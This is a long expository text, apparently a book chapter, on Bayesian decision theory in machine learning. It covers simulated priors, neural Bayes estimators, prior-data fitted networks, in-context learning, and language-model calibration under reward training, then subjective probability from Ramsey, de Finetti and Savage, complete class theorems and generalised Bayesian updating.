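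Suppose a program generates a million sequences, each time drawing a coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 and tossing the coin three times. About 333,000 sequences begin with two heads, and about 250,000 of those have a third. After two heads, a network therefore minimizes its log loss by predicting a 0.75 probability of a third, the same value that Bayes' rule gives. Now suppose the program draws the probability from a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which favours fairly balanced coins. About 273,000 sequences begin with two heads and about 159,000 of those have a third, so the best prediction after two heads is 0.58.

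| Tosses shown to the network | Trained on uniform biases | Trained on Beta(5, 5) biases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads in 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 90 heads in 100 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The distribution of training tasks thus acts as the prior, so whoever builds the simulator chooses the prior, even if they don't think of it that way. If a casino's coins are nearly all fair, the network trained on uniform biases will still assign probability 0.75 to heads after seeing two heads. More training on the same simulator will only bring it closer to the posterior predictive distribution for the wrong prior.

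### Neural Bayes estimators

Statisticians use the same approach to estimate parameters. Sainsbury-Dale, Zammit-Mangion and Huser (2022), in *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators*, train a network that takes a dataset and returns an estimate of θ. They draw many parameter values from the prior, simulate datasets for each, and average the loss between θ and the network's estimate. This average approximates the Bayes risk, and lowering it brings the network closer to the Bayes estimator. The method needs a program that can simulate data, but not a formula for the likelihood. This makes it useful for some models of extreme weather, in which the number of terms in the likelihood grows faster than exponentially with the number of observations.

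A network trained as a Bayes estimator outputs the best action directly. As Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues note, the training loss determines which summary of the posterior the network outputs. A quantile loss, for example, gives the ends of an interval. A user who trained for the mean and later needs a quantile has to train another network.

Applied to extremes of surface temperature in the Red Sea, the trained method produced estimates and confidence intervals for hundreds of temperature maps in a fraction of a second. *Fast Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation for Lévy Processes* (2025) extends the approach to Lévy processes, a family of random processes that can jump and are often easy to simulate.

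The training distribution includes the size of the datasets. Suppose a network sees only the proportion of heads and trains only on pairs of tosses, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads. It learns the estimates 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for proportions of 0, 0.5 and 1. If it interpolates linearly between these, it outputs 0.70 for 90 heads in 100 tosses, because it treats the proportion as if it came from two tosses. The Bayes estimate is 0.89. Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues recommend training separate networks for different sample sizes, or randomizing the sample size in the simulation.

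### Prior-data fitted networks

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to output the whole posterior predictive distribution, and called the results prior-data fitted networks. They prove that the training loss equals, up to an additive constant, the expected divergence between the exact posterior predictive and the network's output. They also prove that the two distributions are identical at the optimum if the network can represent the exact one.

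The first test used Gaussian processes, a model of unknown smooth functions for which the exact answer can be computed. The network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. With a further prior on the smoothness and scale of the functions, there was no exact formula, but the network still came closer to the right distribution than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times as fast as the quicker one. For a continuous quantity such as a price, the network outputs a probability for each of many narrow ranges.

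The best-known successors are the TabPFN models, which make predictions for ordinary tables of data. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, note that the second version trained on simulated tables of up to 2,048 rows and remained highly competitive on tables of up to 10,000, and that TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 gained accuracy by going from 12 layers to 18 or 24. To show how a transformer could compute a posterior predictive for Gaussian processes, they construct weights with which each layer performs one step of an iterative solver for the predictive mean and variance, and a small final network turns these into the bar chart. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. It grows when the dataset is much larger than those in training, though deeper networks can partly offset this. Without a normalising step in the attention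 layers, their trained models failed outside the training range.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but a trained network may compute something else. On house prices in Sacramento, a trained network's predictions closely matched those of a Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby sales. The prior matters most in those areas, and a buyer there would most want the predicted spread of prices to be accurate.

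Some developers adjust a trained network by taking a few gradient steps on the examples in the prompt. Wakayama analyses this in a simplified linear setting and finds that the correction equals a posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. Taking more steps weakens this prior and gives the examples more weight. The adjustment can help when the training prior was wrong, but any fixed number of steps will be too many for some prompts and too few for others.

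### In-context learning as Bayesian prediction

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in-context learning is posterior prediction, with documents in the role of simulated tasks.

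In their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography that gives name, nationality and occupation". To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. The prompt's examples are evidence about the concept, and the prediction averages over concepts, weighted by their posterior probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of relevant documents follow a name with an occupation and 10% with a nationality, and that a phrase like "Einstein was German" has probability 0.5 under the nationality concept and 0.05 under the occupation concept. One such example raises the probability of the nationality concept from 10% to 53%, a second to 92%, and a third to 99%.

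Prompts do not look like training documents. Biographies, for example, rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most probable answer still becomes the best one as the number of examples grows, provided each example adds more information about the concept than the unusual format removes. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (a simple kind of random text generator), and that the prompt's concept is among those in training. It does not establish that the probabilities themselves are right.

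They also trained small transformers and an older kind of network on artificial text with this structure, and both learned in context. Larger models learned in context better even when their training loss was the same, which the theory does not explain. Kang and colleagues have since strengthened the case that transformers can do the computation, at least for Gaussian processes. The evidence on widely used language models is less favourable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, conclude from experiments with Llama 2, GPT-4 and others that these models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. The proposal probably describes an ideal predictor better than it describes any particular model.

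### The probability of a text and the probability that it is true

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they predict the next token of ordinary text under log loss. The population minimiser is the distribution of continuations in the training text, so the state z is what a document goes on to say, not whether the document is right. A model that predicts correctly gives "brain" a high probability after both "We use only ten percent of our" and "It is a myth that we use only ten percent of our", because people write both sentences.

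A model can also phrase the same answer in many ways, which splits the answer's probability across different strings. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of France. Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that express the answer solves this problem, but the total is still only the probability that the text would continue with some version of "Paris".

The two probabilities agree in contexts, such as an exam key, where people mostly write down right answers, or at least are wrong no more often than the model's spread implies. Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, sampled 50 replies from the model, and had another model group the replies by meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters,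 base models (those with pretraining only) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, though less often right.

The theory also predicts an exception. To correct its confidence in an answer, a model has to adjust the first token it writes, so the question alone must determine roughly how its answers will be distributed. This condition fails for hard mathematics with written reasoning, where the answer emerges only at the end. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed badly calibrated on mathematics. On school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

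### What reward training does to the distribution

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further so that it gives answers people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model's weights change so as to earn more reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe what this does to the distribution. Reward alone would push all the probability onto the single best-scoring text. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model p0:

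E_π[r(y)] − b · KL(π‖p0)

Here π is the new model's distribution over answers y, r(y) is the reward, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Define p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/b)/Z, where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

b log Z − b · KL(π‖p*)

so the optimum is π = p*. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, only the second earns a reward of 1, and b = 1. The weights become 0.7 and 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815. They add up to 1.515, and dividing by that gives about 0.46 and 0.54.

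| Penalty strength b | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with p0 as the prior and exp(r/b) as the likelihood. With b = 1, the reward raises the odds of the second answer as much as would evidence that is 2.7 times as probable if that answer is true as if the first is. The algebra is correct, but the result is a belief about the world only if the reward measures evidence that the answer is true, which a reward for politeness does not.

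Even a reward for correct answers has this effect. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated after pretraining, and on one kind of question it gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each matching how often that answer is correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The model can't tell on which of these questions the second answer is correct, so the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. With b = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. Its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.992, although it is still correct only 70% of the time.

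Sampling from the new distribution gives a right answer almost 70% of the time, up from 58% with the old one. Reward training moves the model towards the Bayes act under 0-1 loss, but its probabilities come to describe how often it gives an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration to right-or-wrong rewards, which are the same whether the model was 51% or 99% confident. The example suggests that these rewards actually favour overconfidence, since the average reward rises as the model puts more probability on its top answer.

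The effect is large at the values of b used in practice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that b is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and show that the optimum raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/b. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally probable at first, then with b = 0.1 the trained model gives that answer with probability 99.9999%. They propose adding a separate bonus for spread-out distributions. At one setting of this bonus, the model reproduces the 80/20 split, so it is calibrated to the raters' opinions, though not necessarily to the facts.

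Real training does not reach the ideal formula exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network may be unable to represent p*. When b is small, the optimiser then favours whichever reachable model gives valid answers most often, even if that model has lost most of the original variety. The formula also does not always sharpen a distribution. In the table, b = 1 leaves the probabilities of the two answers closer together than before. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on the reward, the original model and the target.

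### Calibration before and after

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives this error and, calculated from their counts, the share of answers with confidence of at least 0.95 that were right.

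| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Right when at least 0.95 confident, base | Right when at least 0.95 confident, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

Some of this may come from the measure. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which rises when an answer contains predictable filler. If the key word is a single token with probability 0.5, an answer of just that word has confidence 0.5, but adding five near-certain tokens raises it to 0.89. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, which would raise the error even if confidence had stayed the same.

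Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat format caused the overconfidence by giving tuned models the same plain prompts as base models. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so they conclude that the change in weights accounts for most of the overconfidence. But by their counts, plain prompts removed about half of the confident errors that tuning had added for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B, so format evidently matters a great deal too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

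Asking a tuned model the same question several times doesn't help much in detecting its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues measured how well disagreement among repeated samples separates wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. When they resampled the confident errors, 68% repeated the same wrong answer.

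Nakkiran and colleagues tried to find which stage of training causes miscalibration. They compared a base model, a version tuned on example answers under log loss, and a version trained further by direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between answers. The first two were better calibrated, and the preference-trained version was clearly overconfident. This fits the theory, because expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and the preference objective does not have this property.

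However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that models tuned on examples alone were overconfident on a broad multiple-choice test. Log loss favours calibrated probabilities only for data like the training data, and a multiple-choice test is unlike the example conversations used for tuning. Replacing the all-or-nothing targets with slightly softened ones reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

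*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), however, found that instruction tuning reduced one kind of calibration error in most model families. It measured this error by comparing the spread of the text a model generates with the model's log loss on human text. The overall variety of a model's text can therefore move closer to that of human text while its confidence in particular facts becomes less well calibrated.

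Overconfidence results from what the reward measures, so a different reward can reduce it. Suppose a model states a confidence c and receives a penalty of (1 − c)² when its answer is right and c² when it is wrong. By the squared-error result above, its expected penalty is lowest when c equals its probability of being right. Developers have begun to train on rewards for stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the confidences stated by models trained this way still cluster at a few high values, and that supervised training on confidence beforehand spreads them out and lowers the calibration error.

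## What subjective and learned probabilities each assume

The formula for the Bayes act works with any probabilities. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who gave subjective probability its modern form, derived probabilities from the choices a person would make. On their account, a probability always belongs to somebody, and a Bayes act is optimal in that person's judgment. A model's 15% chance of kidney disease comes from lowering the log loss on past patients, not from anyone's choices, so a clinic that uses the number as a belief adds an assumption.

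### Probabilities derived from choices

Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" measured a belief by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a doctor is indifferent between receiving 2 for certain and a bet that pays 10 if a patient has kidney disease and nothing otherwise. Ramsey took the ratio of the differences, (2 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.2, as her degree of belief in the disease. The payoffs have to be in units of utility, because a second thousand pounds may matter less to her than the first. To find those units, Ramsey used a proposition that the doctor considers as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then moving from B to A is worth as much to her as moving from D to C.

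Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped interpreting these numbers psychologically and instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

De Finetti's work of 1937 shows that a person's betting prices must follow the rules of probability to avoid a certain loss. Suppose the doctor would pay up to 0.15 for a ticket worth 1 if the patient is sick, and up to 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if he is healthy. Someone can sell her both for 1.05, and since exactly one will pay out, she loses 0.05 whatever happens. If her prices added up to 0.95 and she would also sell at them, someone could buy both tickets from her, and she would again lose 0.05. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to 1, and similar arguments give the other rules of probability. Prices of 0.15 and 0.85 pass this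 test, but so do prices of 0.99 and 0.01, so consistency alone doesn't determine which probabilities she should hold.

De Finetti also explained the "unknown bias" of a coin without assuming a true bias. Suppose a person judges that the probability of a sequence of tosses, whatever its length, depends only on the number of heads and not on their order. De Finetti proved that her probabilities must then be the same as if the coin had a fixed bias and she had a prior over it. For example, she might give probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed order. Someone with a uniform prior over the bias would give the same four probabilities, and after seeing one head, both people would give probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss. On this account, the predictive probabilities are the beliefs, and the parameter is a convenient way of organising them.

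*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) derives probability and utility together from seven postulates about preferences between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. The best-known postulate is the sure-thing principle. If a doctor would order a scan supposing that the patient smokes, and would also order it supposing that he doesn't, she should order it without asking whether he smokes. Comparisons between bets give her probabilities numerical values. Suppose she would rather win a prize if the patient is sick than win it if ten tosses of a fair coin produce one of 204 listed sequences, but would prefer the coin bet if the list had 205. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, so her probability that he is sick lies between 0.1992 and 0.2002.

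*On rereading Savage* (2021) states the theorem that preferences satisfy Savage's postulates if and only if they rank acts by expected utility under a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function. A person with such preferences behaves as if she had both, but need not be aware of either.

Savage called this view of probability personalistic and contrasted it with two others. On a "necessary" view, a probability measures how far some propositions logically support another, so two people with the same evidence ought to agree. On an objectivistic view, probability describes repeatable events such as coin tosses, so the claim that this particular man has kidney disease has either no probability or a probability of 0 or 1. Savage's own view requires only that a person be consistent. Two reasonable doctors may read the same chart and assign probabilities of 10% and 30%, and Savage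 doubted that argument could settle every such difference.

Savage defended the postulates by asking readers how they would react if they noticed themselves violating one. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gave the postulates less authority. In his view, an expected-utility analysis argues by comparing a decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. It seems close for a clinic that screens thousands of similar patients, but it is much looser for a one-time decision whose possible outcomes nobody has managed to list.

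### What fitting leaves out

Savage's person has a probability for every event she can describe and a preference between any two acts. A fitted classifier has far less. For example, a kidney-disease classifier outputs a probability for one label and has no preferences or loss function of its own.

Training also depends on chance. Neural networks usually start from random weights and see their data in a random order, so two runs on the same records could give the same man probabilities of 8% and 12%, on opposite sides of the clinic's 10% threshold. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues count the random seed as part of the data. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it treats a number unrelated to a man's kidneys as evidence for a belief about them.

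The person in Savage's theory also makes no logical mistakes, so she can't be uncertain about any mathematical statement that a proof could settle. Savage thought this ruled out a truly formal theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures, though de Finetti seemed more hopeful to him. Language models routinely give arithmetic answers probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which Savage's theory doesn't allow, even if those probabilities match how often the answers are right.

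*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines Bayes optimality by assuming that the model's distribution represents "our best knowledge" of the state. Training can't guarantee this, so a person or organisation has to decide that the model's output is the best knowledge they have.

### Whose belief the number is

The model itself is one candidate for Savage's "person". Savage allowed the person to be a family, a corporation or a nation, since economists had noticed that organisations sometimes behave like individuals. His postulates don't exclude software, but they do require preferences. A classifier makes no choices, but a language model that recommends for or against screening does, so researchers can test whether its choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single loss. Anyone who says the model has beliefs in Savage's sense is predicting that its choices will fit.

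In some cases, the model's output is more plausibly the designer's belief. Someone who writes the simulator for a prior-data fitted network has chosen its prior, so she is committed to the predictions that follow from it. If those predictions seem absurd to her for ordinary coins, she should change the simulator. With a model of health records, she chooses the data, the architecture and the stopping rule, but she has no opinion about the 70-year-old man until she runs the model. She may also know that the model is overconfident about some group of patients. Calling its output her belief commits her to betting at the model's odds on every possible input, and few developers would agree to that.

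The third reading fits Savage's theory best. A doctor who sees 15% and acts on it adopts the number as her own belief, and she has the preferences and responsibility that the model lacks. If she uses 15% to justify a screening test, she should also use it in other decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug that harms people with kidney disease, even though the loss is different. If she is unwilling to, she was using the number as an excuse for screening and did not believe it. This reading does not give her a reason to adopt the number in the first place.

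### Treating the model as an expert

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988 a way of expressing trust in an expert within one's own probabilities. Applied to the doctor and her model, the condition is

P(sick | the model gives q) = q

for every value of q. The P here is the doctor's own subjective probability, so deferring to a model does not remove the subjective element from her decision. It moves it into a judgement about the model, for which a record of calibration is the usual evidence.

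The condition holds for a doctor who knows the model's output and nothing else relevant. Suppose she notices that the man has swollen ankles, which are not among the model's inputs. If, among patients to whom the model gives 15%, this sign is three times as common in the sick as in the healthy, it triples the odds of 0.15 to 0.85 and raises the probability to about 35%. A clinic with a screening threshold of 25% should now screen him, whereas keeping to the model's 15% would ignore this evidence and leave him unscreened.

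Deferring to two models at once is even harder. Suppose 20% of all patients have the disease and two models each give the man 30%. If the models' outputs are independent among the sick and among the healthy, each output multiplies the odds by 1.71 and the probability rises to 42%. If one model is a copy of the other, the second output adds no information and the probability stays at 30%. The doctor could satisfy Gaifman's condition for each model separately and still not know which probability to use.

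Under David Lewis's "Principal Principle" of 1980, someone who is certain that the present objective chance of an event is x should believe in the event to degree x, whatever else she knows, unless she has information about how the event turns out. Chance would be a stronger reason to defer than expertise, because it makes other evidence from the past irrelevant. If the model's 15% were the chance of disease, the doctor could disregard the evidence from the ankles.

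But the man already has kidney disease or he doesn't, and on Lewis's account a settled fact has a chance of 1 or 0. The model estimates how often the disease occurs among people with his profile, and that frequency changes if the profile includes more tests. Chance applies more naturally to the next toss of a coin. Even there, someone who has only an uncertain estimate of the chance should average over its possible values, as the posterior predictive does.

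### Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

Even if preferences come first, a model's choices may not reveal its beliefs, because different beliefs can lead to the same choices when preferences also differ. Suppose two doctors use the questionnaire that flags 90% of sick people and 40% of healthy ones. One believes that 20% of the people who fill it in are sick and considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless test. The other believes that 50% are sick and considers a missed case 2.25 times as bad. Both would test everyone the questionnaire flags and no one else.

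| | Believes 20%, missed case costs 9 | Believes 50%, missed case costs 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease after a flag | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Probability of disease without a flag | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Threshold for screening | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Decision after a flag | Screen | Screen |
| Decision without a flag | Do not screen | Do not screen |

No other questionnaire or blood test would separate them. Choose any positive weight w(z) for each state, multiply the beliefs by it, and divide the losses by it:

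p′(z) = p(z) w(z)/W and l′(a, z) = l(a, z)/w(z), where W = Σ p(z) w(z)

The weights cancel in the expected loss, so E_p′[l′(a, z)] = E_p[l(a, z)]/W. Dividing every action's expected loss by the same number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The table uses a weight of 4 for disease and 1 for health. Since Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of beliefs by the same likelihoods, the rankings still match after new evidence.

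An observer can infer someone's belief from bets on a prize unrelated to screening if the prize is worth the same to the bettor in both states. Suppose the patient himself is betting, and money would be worth four times as much to him if he were ill, because he would have treatment to pay for. If he thinks he has a 20% chance of being ill, he will be indifferent between winning 10 if he is ill and winning 10 if he is well, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him in both states would record his belief as 50%.

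Savage's theorem gives unique probabilities because it assumes that each consequence has the same utility in every state. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Jacques Drèze in 1961 and Robert Aumann, in an exchange with Savage, noted that the probabilities are not unique without this assumption. Savage told Aumann that his book's discussion of "small worlds", the simplified models people use to frame decisions, reflected his awareness of the difficulty. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

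Someone who thinks of beliefs only as a way to summarise choices may not mind this difference, since both doctors' numbers summarise the same behaviour. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues instead that representations which determine the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent. The screening case supports this. If the patient's family asked how likely the disease was, the two doctors would give different answers, and only one could match the frequency of the disease.

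The same ambiguity arises in ordinary training. Developers often give rare cases extra weight in the loss so that a classifier doesn't neglect them. If each sick patient counts four times in the log loss, the best output for a group in which 20% are sick is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8), or 50%. Because the output already reflects this weighting, a clinic should divide its missed-case loss of 9 by four and use 2.25. If it uses 9, it counts the seriousness of a miss twice and screens the unflagged people, to whom the classifier gives 14%, when only 4% of them are sick.

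Researchers who infer a language model's beliefs from its decisions therefore have to supply the loss. They can state it in the prompt, as Smolin and Wilder did for kidney screening, but they still have to assume that the model's choices reflect the stated loss.

### Why "Bayes for some prior" is a weak description

Finding a prior that makes a rule optimal doesn't establish much either. Wald's theorem, which statisticians call the complete class theorem, says that under certain conditions every undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. (A rule is undominated if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in one.)

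With two states, a plot shows why it holds. Each screening rule is a point whose coordinates are its risk for the sick and its risk for the healthy. With the questionnaire's figures, "screen everyone" is at (0, 1), "screen the flagged" at (0.9, 0.4), "screen nobody" at (9, 0) and "screen the unflagged" at (8.1, 0.6). If the clinic may also choose between rules at random, the points it can reach fill the quadrilateral with these four corners.

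If the prior probability of disease is p, we rank the points by p × (risk for the sick) + (1 − p) × (risk for the healthy). Points that tie lie on a straight line whose slope depends on p. The undominated rules form the lower-left edge of the region. We can draw a line through any point on that edge with the whole region on its far side, and the line's slope gives a prior under which the rule at that point is best.

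| Rule | Priors under which it is best |
|---|---|
| Screen nobody | Up to 4.7% sick |
| Screen the flagged | 4.7% to 40% sick |
| Screen everyone | 40% sick or more |
| Screen the unflagged | None |

A clinic that screens nobody therefore follows a Bayes rule, even if 20% of its patients are sick and its loss is more than three times what it would be if it screened the flagged patients. Requiring a rule to be Bayes for some prior excludes only foolish rules like the one in the last row.

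The theorem includes limits because some reasonable rules match no prior exactly. Suppose we measure an unknown quantity once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and want to estimate it under squared-error loss. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the Bayes estimate is the measurement multiplied by v/(1 + v). The multiplier approaches 1 as v grows, but no proper prior gives exactly the measurement, even though that estimate is undominated. A limit of Bayes rules can also be dominated. Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that reporting the measurements unchanged is a dominated rule when three or more such quantities are estimated together.

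In a preface dated 1971, Savage wrote that the careful study of undominated rules leads "almost inexorably" to recognising personal probabilities, although he did not mean this with mathematical finality. The theorem shows that a prior exists for each undominated rule, but not that anyone holds that prior. A decision-maker can still use the theorem to examine her own policy. A clinic director who screens everyone can ask whether she really thinks that at least 40% of her patients are sick. If she doesn't, she should change either the policy or the losses she believes she is using.

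### What a posterior means when no model is true

Using Bayes' rule for a coin assumes that some bias θ produced the tosses. Models of patients or text rarely contain the process that produced their data, a problem statisticians call misspecification. In their 1994 textbook on Bayesian theory, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called problems M-closed when one of the listed models is true. Clarke and Yao divide the remaining problems by whether a best predictor exists. In M-complete problems one exists but is out of reach, perhaps because it is too complicated to write down, while in M-open problems none exists.

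What a prior means depends on the type of problem. When one of the models is true, a prior probability can measure belief that a particular model is the true one. When the best predictor is unavailable, it can express only an expectation about which models will approximate that predictor well. In the M-open case, Clarke and Yao treat each predictor as an action, and the prior as a weight for how likely that action is to be the best. One of their examples is the complete works of Shakespeare, treated as a string of letters. Language models predict such strings well, so a useful predictor evidently doesn't need a true model, but the weights inside it are then hard to interpret as beliefs that anything is true.

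Suppose a Bayesian fits a logistic regression on weight alone to data on the disease that affects 20% of light patients, 5% of middle-weight patients and 20% of heavy ones. As she collects more data, her posterior will narrow around a flat line at 15%, and she will become almost certain that this is the best model of that form. If she reads the posterior as a belief about risk, she will also be almost certain that middle-weight patients have a 15% risk, which is three times the true figure.

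Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, define θ0 as the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A prior can then express beliefs about where θ0 lies whether or not the model family contains the true distribution. If it does, θ0 is the true parameter. They argue that without some such definition, inference about a parameter is meaningless unless the model is right.

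They then dispense with the model altogether. Suppose a shop wants to know only the median delay of its parcels. The median minimises the expected absolute error, so the shop can place a prior π on possible medians and update it with the loss itself:

π(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) exp(−l(θ, x))

If l is the negative log-likelihood, the formula is Bayes' rule. For other losses, the main argument for it is coherence, meaning that updating on one batch of data and then another should give the same result as updating on both together. Bissiri and colleagues prove that this requirement leads to the exponential form.

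Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the loss remains open. Take ten parcels, of which four arrive on time, three are a day late, two are two days late and one is ten days late. The total absolute error is 15 days for a median of 1 and 19 days for a median of 2. If these are the only candidates and they start out equally probable, the difference of 4 makes a median of 1 about 98% probable. Measuring the same delays in weeks reduces the difference to 4/7 and the probability to 64%. Ordinary Bayesian updating avoids this because a change of units shifts the log-likelihood of every candidate by the same amount. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways of choosing a scale, but a likelihood would have settled it without this extra input.

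McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, dispute that a posterior obtained by updating through a loss is normally a belief. They use "belief posterior" only for a conditional belief that comes from a joint probability model, as in Savage's theory. A decision posterior is instead a rule for choosing among actions at random, with weights that depend on the data. They show that updating through a loss is ordinary Bayesian updating if and only if the loss equals a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data.

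One of their examples takes the loss Σy²/(2σ²) for an unknown spread σ. Suppose the squares of ten observations add up to 10, and σ = 1 and σ = 10 start out equally probable. The losses are 5 and 0.05, so the update gives σ = 10 a weight of 99.3%, although the observations have a typical size of 1. The normal negative log-likelihood also contains the term n log σ, which would make σ = 1 overwhelmingly probable. Without that term, the wider spread has the smaller loss on every dataset except one of all zeros. No likelihood can do this, because the probabilities of all possible datasets must add up to one under each σ, so they can't all be higher under one σ than under another.

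As with Wald's theorem, meeting McAlinn and Takanashi's condition shows that a suitable probability model exists, but not that anyone believes it. Suppose a clinic weighs "screen" against "don't screen" by exponentiating its losses of 1 and 9 on past patients. A likelihood that reproduces these weights exists, but nobody believes it. It treats "screen" as the hypothesis that 63% of patients are sick, and "don't screen" as the hypothesis that about one in 13,000 is. (McAlinn and Takanashi's shortcut for recognising such cases would wrongly reject this one, because it leaves out the data-only term that their theorem allows.)

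Decision posteriors need their own justification, because choosing at random never has a lower expected loss than the best fixed action. McAlinn and Takanashi show that the exponential weights are optimal when the objective also includes a penalty for moving away from a baseline distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The baseline distribution, which looked like a prior belief, is then a default rule. Reward training with a KL penalty has the same objective, so a language model's probabilities after such training are also a decision posterior, unless the reward is a log-likelihood.

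The classification also affects how one may compare models. Bayesians often prefer the model that gave the observed data the higher probability, but for a decision posterior the corresponding total depends on arbitrary conventions. McAlinn and Takanashi cite two standard versions of the empirical likelihood loss that differ by n log n. With 100 observations, switching between them multiplies the total by 10^200 and leaves the posterior unchanged. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing such procedures by the proper scores of their predictions instead.

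### Worst cases and sets of probabilities

Someone who has no probabilities she trusts can still choose a rule by the minimax approach, which Wald brought into statistics. She picks the rule whose worst risk over the states is smallest. For the questionnaire, the minimax rule screens everyone with a flag and a random third of those without one. Its risk is 0.6 for both the sick and the healthy, so its average loss is 0.6 however many people are sick. "Screen the flagged" has a lower average loss if 20% are sick (0.50) but a higher one if 60% are (0.70).

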